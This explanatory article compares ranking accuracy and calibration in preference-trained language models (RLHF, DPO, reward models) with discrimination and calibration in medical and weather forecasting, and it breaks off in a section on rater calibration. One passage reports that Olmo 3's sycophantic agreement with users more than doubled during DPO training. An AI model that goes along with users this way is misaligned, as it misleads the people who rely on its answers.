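# Ranking accuracy and calibrated probability in preference-trained language models

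## How preference training works and what its metrics record

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers adjust the model using records of which of two responses a person or another AI system preferred. This stage usually follows supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. The two best-known preference training techniques are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

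A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. Researchers call the model in training the policy. Users see samples from its distribution, but the metrics developers watch during training mostly measure whether the better of two responses scores higher. Forecasters call this property discrimination and distinguish it from calibration, which is whether the probabilities themselves are right.

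### From comparisons to a reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and OpenAI converted each ranking into every possible pair of responses (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so any single label is noisy.

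Recent pipelines rely on AI instead. The preference data for Olmo 3, an open model from late 2025, included 125,000 pairs in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred response and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. Nobody judged these pairs individually. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), another 125,000 pairs came from a GPT judge and 10,000 from multi-turn conversations. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a strong contrast between the responses in a pair as critical for improvement.

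To turn comparisons into scores, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. Each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, so equal rewards give a 50% chance, and the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds. This is a strong assumption because it constrains how preferences combine, and real preferences need not follow that constraint. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) points out that, under this assumption, if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, then A must beat C with probability 0.778.

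A reward model is a separate network that estimates r. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual construction: take a language model and add a small output layer that produces one number for a prompt and response. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

averaged over the pairs. The loss is large when the model scores the rejected response higher, and it shrinks toward zero as the preferred response pulls ahead. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team simply shifted the scores until the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

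### The penalised objective and its optimum

In RLHF, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the policy toward responses with higher scores. Unchecked, this would drive the policy to wherever the scores are highest, including regions where the reward model is wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already included the standard remedy, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. That starting model, normally the product of supervised fine-tuning, is the reference model, π_ref. Writing π for the policy, the aim is to maximise

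average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is estimated by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The constant β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for departing from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that the penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto single high-reward answers.

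This objective has an exact solution, which the post-training researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a 2026 course on RLHF, derives in a few steps. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log [ π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

over responses from the policy. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), makes it one. What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and this new distribution, minus log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence never falls below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the new distribution itself:

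π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and 60% of raters prefer one of them. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The optimal policy makes the preferred response 1.5 times as probable as the other at β = 1, and about 58 times as probable at β = 0.1. Now suppose a faulty reward model doubles every gap. Every pair stays in the same order, but at β = 0.1 the preferred response becomes roughly 3,300 times as probable as the other. The optimal policy depends on the size of the reward gaps, which ranking accuracy does not measure.

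### How DPO does without a reward model

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, since it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it by solving the optimum for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Substituting the policy in training for the optimal one leaves the DPO loss:

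loss = −log σ( β log [π(preferred | x) / π_ref(preferred | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)] )

The quantity β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] is the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. The policy thus serves as its own reward model, and Rafailov and colleagues reduced the two later stages of RLHF to one loss on a fixed set of preference pairs. Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, and it pushes harder on pairs where the rejected response has the higher implicit reward.

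DPO is simpler than classic RLHF and uses less memory. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts two models in memory for DPO and four for classic RLHF. DPO is now well established but not dominant. Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 among the 2025 models that used DPO or a variant, and judges that it can lead to a good model but not the best one. In Olmo 3's training, DPO comes after supervised fine-tuning and before a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

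### What a training log shows

The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of a widely used open-source training library, lists what a DPO run records. Apart from bookkeeping such as the learning rate, nearly everything is calculated from the responses in the preference dataset.

At the first step of training, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and the DPO loss on every pair is −log(½), about 0.693. A sample log in Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* shows a loss of 0.684 about 8% of the way through a run. A falling loss means that, on these pairs, the probability of preferred responses is rising relative to that of rejected ones, compared with the reference model. The loss doesn't measure absolute probabilities, so halving the probability of both responses in a pair would leave it unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the loss is an even poorer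 guide to progress. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that it can fluctuate while performance improves, and recommends watching the mean reward and the KL divergence first.

Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher reward. A margin of 0.001 counts as much as a margin of 5. In DPO, the rewards are implicit, and reward accuracy depends on the policy only through the ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's. In RLHF, developers compute reward accuracy for the separate reward model, often before policy training begins, so it doesn't measure the policy. Noisy labels limit how high reward accuracy can reasonably be expected to go.

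The margin is the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected responses, so it measures the size of the difference, which accuracy ignores. But it scales with β, so margins from runs with different values of β are not comparable. A few easy pairs can also raise the average while the model still ranks hard pairs incorrectly. Logging conventions vary too. The Thinking Machines log lists average rewards of 0.0536 and 0.0322, a difference of 0.0215, but a margin of 0.0021. The margin is about a tenth of the difference, probably because it was multiplied by β an extra time.

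The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses are the entries most closely related to what the policy will generate, because they do not involve the reference model. They can show that preferred responses have become less likely even when the margin does not. But they cover only two of a practically unlimited number of possible responses to each prompt, and a 300-token response has a total probability of only about 10⁻²⁹ even if every token has probability 0.8. When both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses gain it, and these entries do not identify which ones.

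Hugging Face's list of metrics for DPO does not include KL divergence from the reference model, because KL is an average over responses sampled from the current policy and DPO trains without sampling. The log for Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* does include it, along with the reward model's scores for the same samples. KL measures how far the policy has moved but does not show whether the move was an improvement. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind plotted performance against KL and saw performance first rise and then fall as the divergence grew.

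### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is easy to confuse with reward accuracy. It is the share of pairs in which the policy itself gives the preferred response the higher probability, without dividing by the reference model's probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) stress this difference in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. A single pair is enough to show it, and the example here uses probabilities far larger than those of real long responses to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

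| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | 1% | 8% |
| Probability under the trained policy | 2% | 4% |
| Implicit reward at β = 0.1 | +0.069 | −0.069 |

Training doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The preferred response now has the higher implicit reward, so the pair counts as a success for reward accuracy, and its loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.626. But the policy still produces the rejected response twice as often as the preferred one, so the pair counts as a failure for ranking accuracy. The share of probability on all other responses rose from 91% to 94%, a change that neither accuracy metric measures. The two metrics can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a policy starts with a strong lead for the preferred response and loses only part of it, the pair counts as a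 success for ranking accuracy and a failure for reward accuracy.

Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy the more practically important of the two, because people sample from the policy and not from its ratio to the reference model, but they do not recommend it as a measure of quality. Length complicates the metric because every additional token lowers a response's probability, and preferred responses tend to be longer. In a fifth of Olmo 3's GPT-judged pairs, before filtering, the gap was 538 tokens or more. Dividing the log-probability by length corrects for this, but Chen and colleagues note that it is unclear how one would sample from the resulting quantity, so the corrected score no longer describes what a user would receive.

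### Deployed behaviour, win rate and the source of the responses

Deployed behaviour here means the distribution of responses a policy samples when people send it prompts. The most common summary of it is the win rate, which is how often a human or AI judge prefers the policy's sampled response to that of a fixed competitor. In an example from Hugging Face, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, a small summarisation model had a preference rate of 64.7% after PPO, compared with 33.0% before.

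Zhang and Ranganath make a formal case for win rate. They require an evaluation to increase with the probability that the judge prefers a response, and to weight each response by how often the model generates it. They prove that only win rate meets both requirements, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities. Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy fail the weighting requirement because they are computed on pairs of responses that the model may rarely generate. The proof concerns what preference data alone can support. The judge may still be wrong, and a win rate against one competitor may not carry over to another.

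A measurement is on-policy if it uses responses sampled from the current policy, and off-policy otherwise. Win rate and the KL divergence in a PPO log are on-policy. The loss, reward accuracy, margin and log-probabilities in a standard DPO log are off-policy, though the degree varies. Pairs sampled from the reference model start on-policy and become more off-policy as training changes the policy, while the Qwen-written pairs in Olmo 3's data were off-policy from the first step.

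The source of the responses also matters in training. Tang and colleagues trained policies with the same loss function, varying only whether the responses came from a fixed dataset or from the policy itself. Training on the policy's own samples gave higher win rates at the same KL divergence, although the policies trained on the fixed dataset were better at picking the preferred response of a pair. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) likewise reported little to no correlation between implicit reward accuracy and win rate for DPO.

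Developers do not always use the training log to make decisions. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) chose β and the learning rate for its DPO runs by average score on separate benchmarks. But benchmark scores after one training stage can be a poor guide to results after the next. Limiting length bias in Olmo 3's preference data lowered benchmark scores after DPO and produced a better model after the reinforcement learning that followed. The log also does not record some changes in behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* tested the answers of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and found that its rate of sycophantic agreement, a tendency to go along with the user, more than doubled during the DPO stage.

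## Discrimination and calibration in forecasting and medicine

Weather forecasters and medical statisticians measure discrimination and calibration separately, and a model can do well on one but badly on the other. A model that predicts heart attacks discriminates well if it gives higher risks to people who go on to have one than to people who don't. It is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often heart attacks occur, so that about 10 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% have one.

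A hypothetical clinic with 200 patients illustrates the difference between discrimination and calibration. Half the patients have a true risk of 10% and half have a true risk of 20%. Patients fall ill at exactly those rates, 10 in the lower-risk group and 20 in the higher-risk group. Model one assigns the two groups risks of 10% and 20%, while model two assigns them 1% and 2%.

### The c-statistic

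The usual measure of discrimination is the concordance statistic, or c-statistic. Among all pairs of one patient who had the event and one who did not, it is the share in which the patient with the event had the higher predicted risk, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. For a yes-or-no outcome, the c-statistic equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, often abbreviated AUC or AUROC. The curve plots the share of patients with the event whose predicted risk is above a threshold against the share of patients without the event whose predicted risk is above it, as the threshold varies.

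In the clinic, 30 patients have the event and 170 do not, which makes 5,100 pairs of one patient with the event and one without. In 1,800 pairs, the patient with the event is in the higher-risk group and the other is in the lower-risk group, so both models order the pair correctly. In 800 pairs the groups are reversed, so both models order the pair incorrectly. In the remaining 2,500, both patients are in the same group and tie. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, so the c-statistic for both models is (1,800 + 1,250) / 5,100, or 0.598.

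The c-statistic depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score, squaring it or taking its logarithm leaves the c-statistic unchanged. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX had a c-statistic (AUC) of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change that figure, but doctors following the new numbers would withhold advanced surgery even from women at extremely high risk.

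Reward accuracy is closely related to the c-statistic, but it compares only responses to the same prompt, whereas the c-statistic compares patients from across the whole population.

### Four levels of calibration

Calibration is harder to define than discrimination, because predicted risks can match observed frequencies coarsely or finely. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) set out four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

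Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall event rate. Model two fails badly, since its risks add up to 3 expected events and 30 occur. ADNEX fails more mildly. In the test on 894 women, there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

Weak calibration also requires the predictions to have the right spread. Statisticians check this by fitting a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the predicted risk. The ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, and a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, with a confidence interval that included 1. The spread of its probabilities was about right, but they were too low overall.

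By "calibration", most people mean moderate calibration. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 10% have the event, and the same holds at every other predicted risk. Analysts check this with a calibration plot, which shows observed frequency against predicted risk. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise curve.

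Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of the model's inputs, such as 60-year-old smokers with high blood pressure, as well as on average across everyone with a predicted risk of 10%. The 2016 article calls this goal unrealistic and even counterproductive because it encourages overly complex models, and recommends moderate calibration instead.

### Expected calibration error and the constant forecast

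Machine-learning researchers often summarize the calibration plot in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins, take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed event rate in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its size. Model one has an ECE of 0. Model two is off by 9 percentage points in one group and 18 in the other, so its ECE is 0.135.

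Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the analyst draws the bins, and errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. If a model swapped the clinic's two groups, giving 20% to the patients whose risk is 10% and 10% to those whose risk is 20%, an ECE calculated with a single wide bin would be zero.

An uninformative forecast can also have a low ECE. Suppose the clinic gives every patient a risk of 15%, the overall event rate. Exactly 15% of these patients fall ill, so the forecast has an ECE of zero and satisfies moderate calibration, failing only the strong level. Yet every pair of patients is tied, so the c-statistic is 0.5. Meteorologists call such base-rate forecasts climatological and use them as a benchmark. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe them as "calibrated by construction" but often lacking in sharpness,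 meaning that they are not concentrated enough on particular outcomes.

### Proper scoring rules

A score for the whole forecast should reflect both discrimination and calibration. The best-known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

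Its main virtue is that a forecaster cannot improve it by shading the truth. If the true risk is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest when q equals p. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the log score is 4.6, and after a forecast of 0.01% it is 9.2, whereas the Brier score for a single forecast never exceeds 1. The loss used to train a Bradley-Terry reward model is a log score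 applied to forecasts of which response a rater will prefer.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues call the c-statistic semi-proper because no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities, but any forecast with the same ordering scores equally well. The mean absolute error, which replaces the Brier score's squared difference with the absolute difference, is worse. It is improper, and in clinical use it gives the wrong model a better score.

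| | Model one | Model two | 15% for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risks | 10% and 20% | 1% and 2% | 15% |
| c-statistic | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.145 | 0.128 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.413 | 0.634 | 0.423 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.255 |
| Patients treated from a 7.5% risk | 200 | 0 | 200 |

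Model one ranks first on both proper scores, and model two ranks last, behind a forecast that gives every patient the same risk. The last row shows the effect on treatment if doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk of 7.5% or more. Using model one, they would treat everybody, which is correct because both true risks exceed the threshold. Model two would lead them to treat nobody, including the 30 patients who will fall ill.

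At this threshold, the constant forecast leads to the same treatment as model one, so model one's ability to separate the groups makes no difference. It matters when the threshold lies between the two groups' risks. Medical statisticians measure this with net benefit, which is the number of patients rightly treated minus the odds at the threshold times the number treated needlessly. At a threshold of 12%, each needless treatment subtracts 0.136 of a needed one. Model one, which now selects only the higher-risk group, has a net benefit of 9.1 needed treatments per 200 patients, compared with 6.8 for treating everyone, as the constant forecast implies.

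### Murphy's decomposition

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a much shorter derivation than Murphy's, but the algebra above is enough to show why the split works. If the event happens in a share o of the cases with the same forecast P, their average Brier score is (P − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaging the first part over all forecast values gives reliability, the squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, for which lower values are better despite the name.

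Averaging the second part gives uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty is ō(1 − ō), where ō is the overall event rate. It measures how unpredictable the events are to someone who knows only that rate, and the forecaster can't affect it. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's event rate o and the overall rate ō. It is large when the forecasts sort cases into groups with very different event rates.

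For the clinic, uncertainty is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. Resolution is 0.05² = 0.0025 for both models because they divide the patients into the same two groups. Model one has a reliability term of zero, so its Brier score is 0.1275 − 0.0025 = 0.125. Model two's reliability term is the average of 0.09² and 0.18², or about 0.020, which is the entire gap between the two models' scores. Because this term is about eight times as large as the resolution, model two scores worse than the constant forecast.

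In Siegert's version of the decomposition, reliability is the amount by which the Brier score would fall if each forecast were recalibrated, meaning replaced with the event rate that followed it. Resolution is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on always forecasting the base rate.

Resolution is not quite the same as discrimination. The model that swaps the two groups also has a resolution of 0.0025, because it still separates them, but its c-statistic is 0.402, which is worse than guessing. The decomposition counts the swap as a reliability error.

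Siegert credits Jochen Bröcker with showing that every proper score, not just squared error, splits in this way. For the log score, the reliability term is the average KL divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities, the same kind of quantity as the penalty in RLHF. In the clinic, the reliability term is 0.221 for model two and zero for model one.

### From meteorology to medicine

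Later work combined resolution and uncertainty into a single term, refinement, which is the Brier score that would remain after perfect recalibration. In the early 1980s, Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg used refinement to compare well-calibrated forecasters, who differ only in how informatively they sort cases. Gneiting and Raftery gave calibration priority, describing the goal of probabilistic forecasting as making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

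Medical researchers gave more weight to the c-statistic, which had become popular for judging diagnostic tests. In *What price perfection?* (1992), the cardiologist George Diamond pointed out that a perfectly calibrated model generally can't have a perfect c-statistic. If true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a model that estimates every risk correctly has a c-statistic of only 5/6, or about 0.83, because outcomes are uncertain for people with middling risks. In the clinic, model one's probabilities are exactly right, but its c-statistic is only 0.598 because the true risks differ so little. Raising it would take new information about the patients.

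The biostatistician Nancy Cook applied the argument to cardiology in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction* (2007). A new blood marker might hardly change the c-statistic but raise a patient's estimated ten-year risk from 8% to 24%, enough to change the recommended treatment. Cook warned that choosing models by the c-statistic alone could eliminate established risk factors such as cholesterol from risk scores. *Discrimination and Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), a guide for clinicians in *JAMA*, called for adequate performance on both properties.

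The most thorough current guidance is *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), published in *The Lancet Digital Health* that December after a 2024 preprint. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues assessed 32 measures on whether each was proper and whether it had a clear purpose, either purely statistical or concerned with the value of decisions. Seventeen measures met both criteria, while the F1 score, which is popular in machine learning, met neither. They regard four items as essential to report: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the event.

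Practice has lagged well behind this advice. *External validation of multivariable prediction models* (2014) reviewed 78 articles that tested models on new patients. Fifty-three of them (68%) did not report evaluating calibration, and only 11 showed a calibration plot. In *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* (2018), discrimination measures were reported for 79% of models and calibration measures for 29%. Reporting was no better for machine learning models. Of the 62 cancer studies in *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* (2022), 76% reported discrimination and 18% reported calibration.

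Calibration reporting looks somewhat better in more recent reviews, but they cover different diseases and some are small, so they don't establish a trend. *Clinical Prediction Models for Prognosis of Colorectal Liver Metastases* (2024) found an AUC in 70 studies and no calibration measure in 30. Of the 28 psychiatric studies in *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* (2024), 11 reported both discrimination and calibration, 16 reported only discrimination, and none reported only calibration. The 2025 review *In-hospital mortality risk prediction models for patients with acute coronary syndrome* found that every study measured discrimination, but five gave no information on calibration. In *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* (2026), 12 of 13 reports gave an AUC and four gave no information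 on calibration.

### Does ranking come first?

One defence of this imbalance is that calibration is easy to repair and discrimination is not. Platt scaling, one of two standard repair methods, fits a logistic regression that converts a model's score into a probability, using only a slope and an intercept. Applied to the log-odds of model two's predictions, a slope of 1.15 and an intercept of 3.10 turn 1% and 2% into 10% and 20%, which match model one's predictions. The other method, isotonic regression, fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the observed outcomes and assumes nothing else about the shape of the curve. This makes it more flexible than Platt scaling but more likely to overfit a small sample.

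Neither method can correct a poor ranking. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the order exactly. Isotonic regression never reverses two cases, though it can tie them, which may shift the c-statistic slightly. The constant forecast remains constant after any recalibration, so it still cannot separate the clinic's two groups. When Van Calster, Collins and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX by logistic regression, all the strictly proper scores improved and the AUC stayed the same. Better discrimination would have required better predictors. Several improper measures of classification got worse, even though the probabilities were closer to the truth.

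Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that reliable forecasts are not hard to produce if they don't have to be informative. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, go further and conclude that calibration should not be used to identify expertise, because a forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small. Foster and Rakesh Vohra had shown in 1998 that a suitable procedure achieves calibration in the long run whatever the outcomes, so a forecaster can be calibrated about the weather without knowing anything about it. Foster and Hart instead treat refinement as the mark of expertise. They also give a simple way to add calibration to an expert's forecasts as they arrive, which is to replace each repeated forecast with the average outcome on the earlier occasions when the expert gave it.

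Calibration matters when people use risk estimates to make decisions. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues argue that a model with a lower AUC can be the more useful one, citing a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, in 2 million British patients. Framingham had a slightly higher AUC (0.776, compared with 0.771 for QRISK2) but overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2 would select 110. Overestimates can also do harm when no threshold is involved. For example, a couple given an inflated chance of a live birth from fertility treatment may undergo a stressful procedure on false hopes.

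*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (2026), which compared ways of predicting deep vein thrombosis, reports that modelling approaches with about the same discrimination can differ substantially in calibration.

A model also has to be recalibrated for the population in which doctors will use it, because disease rates vary between hospitals, referral patterns shift, and treatments improve. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease based on patients from 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. In Innsbruck, 44% did. The model's predictions for Innsbruck patients were too high and too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63, even though the disease was more common there. Correcting them required re-estimating the model on Innsbruck patients. Recalibration therefore depends on local outcome data, which take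 ten years to collect for a ten-year risk.

*Against reflexive recalibration* (2025) criticises researchers for adjusting models without asking why they were miscalibrated. The Framingham heart disease model, developed on a mostly white European population, overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, and underestimated it for Indigenous Australians. In each case, researchers replaced the model's original averages with local ones without discussing the cause of the error. If the model lacked a relevant risk factor, for example, local averages would correct the overall level of predicted risk but leave errors for individual patients.

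Some of the best theoretical support for calibration comes from Foster and Hart, who also dismissed it as a test of expertise. Their *Proper Calibeating* (2026) considers a person who repeatedly takes the best action according to a forecast. They prove that the person's regret equals the forecast's calibration error, measured with the scoring rule that fits the person's goals. Regret here is how much better the person could have done by replacing each forecast value with the event rate that actually followed it. A calibrated forecast therefore leaves no such regret for any decision-maker with bounded gains and losses. Refinement has no comparable guarantee. In one of their examples, both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, and which one is more refined depends on the scoring rule.

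In a related result for medicine, the 2016 article on the four levels shows that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model do no harm, meaning that they are no worse on average than treating everyone or treating no one. The constant forecast is also moderately calibrated, so moderate calibration ensures safety in this sense more than usefulness.

Ranking matters more than calibration when a team is choosing which model to build, provided that someone will later recalibrate the model on outcomes from the place where it is used. Discrimination limits what recalibration can achieve. But the reviews suggest that many researchers never measure calibration, so they cannot tell whether a model needs recalibrating. If people will use a model without recalibrating it, a high AUC is no evidence that its probabilities are safe to act on.

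Good discrimination and calibration together do not guarantee that a model benefits patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show that a model can keep good discrimination or calibration after deployment and still harm patients through self-fulfilling prophecies. If a model predicts that a group of patients will do badly and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the patients do badly and the prediction looks accurate.

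### Uses that need order and uses that need level

Ranking patients correctly is enough when capacity is fixed. A hospital with ten free intensive-care beds can admit the ten patients with the highest scores, and a radiologist can read the most suspicious scans first, whatever scale the scores are on. The probabilities themselves matter when a decision depends on the patient's own risk, such as whether that risk exceeds a treatment threshold, whether surgery is worthwhile, or whether a drug's protection against stroke outweighs its risk of bleeding. They also matter for planning. A hospital that used model two to forecast demand would prepare for 3 cases and receive 30.

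A threshold tuned on outcome data can sometimes work without calibrated probabilities. For ADNEX, treating a missed cancer as nine times as harmful as unnecessary advanced surgery implies a threshold of 10%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues found that a threshold of 6% minimized total harm in their data, as one would expect from a model that underestimates risk. The tuned threshold compensates for the miscalibration, but tuning requires the same outcome data as recalibration, and the result works for only one ratio of harms.

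Calibration can also affect ranking when scores from different sources are combined in one list. Suppose two hospitals share a waiting list, and the first uses model one while the second uses model two. Each hospital's own patients are in the right order, but a patient from the second hospital with a true risk of 20% has a score of 2% and waits behind every patient from the first hospital, including those with a true risk of 10%.

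## What calibration can mean for a preference-trained model

A medical risk model forecasts an event that later happens or doesn't, so anyone can compare its probabilities with outcomes. A pretrained language model also makes forecasts, about the next token in human-written text, but preference training then optimizes it for reward instead. If the trained policy samples one reply 98% of the time and another 2%, no later event can show that the split should have been 60 to 40. Calling the policy calibrated therefore requires saying what its probabilities should match.

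Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that researchers use "calibration" for several different properties. Three of them matter here, and each has its own target and test.

| | Rater calibration | Distribution calibration | Confidence calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A reward model or AI judge comparing two responses | The policy, over the responses it might sample | A model answering a question, through its answer's probability or a stated percentage |
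| Target | The share of raters who prefer the first response | A named distribution, such as a population's survey answers | How often answers given with that confidence are right |
| Matching measure of discrimination | Reward accuracy | Ranking accuracy | How often right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones |
| Test | Have several raters judge each pair, then compare predicted and observed shares | Compare the policy's probabilities, or a large set of its samples, with the target | Plot accuracy against confidence on questions with known answers |

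These properties can be related in practice. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) measured two of them in text classifiers for subjective tasks: whether the classifier's probabilities matched the spread of annotators' labels, and whether its confidence matched its accuracy. Training on the full spread of labels instead of the majority label improved both. The best version of one classifier, RoBERTa-base, had about a third of the original expected calibration error.

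### Comparing a reward model with its raters

Rater calibration is the closest of the three to the medical case because a rater's choice is an event. If a Bradley-Terry reward model scores one response 0.41 above another, it predicts that 60% of raters will choose the higher-scoring response. If every reward gap were doubled, the model would predict 69% for the same pair.

Testing the forecast requires votes, but many datasets keep only the majority verdict, which can make a well-calibrated reward model look underconfident. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A in every pair, and the reward model correctly predicts 60%. With five raters per pair, the majority favours A in 68% of pairs, and with a very large panel it favours A in all of them. Measured against these labels, the model appears underconfident by 8 percentage points in the first case and 40 in the second. For labels that are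 themselves probabilities, *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) proposes comparing the average prediction in each bin with the average label probability instead of with yes-or-no outcomes.

Small panels also add noise. If the true share is 60% and four people vote, even a perfect forecast has an expected squared error of 0.06 against the observed share. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proves that such noise adds the same expected amount to every model's error, so it doesn't systematically favour one model over another.

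Suitable data are scarce. Chen and colleagues noted in 2024 that the vast majority of preference datasets either used one rater per pair or released only aggregated labels. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) faced the same shortage in training AI judges to state calibrated preference probabilities, with the Brier and log scores as rewards. It used another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, to supply preference labels at scale, so the judges were trained to predict that model's preferences rather than people's.

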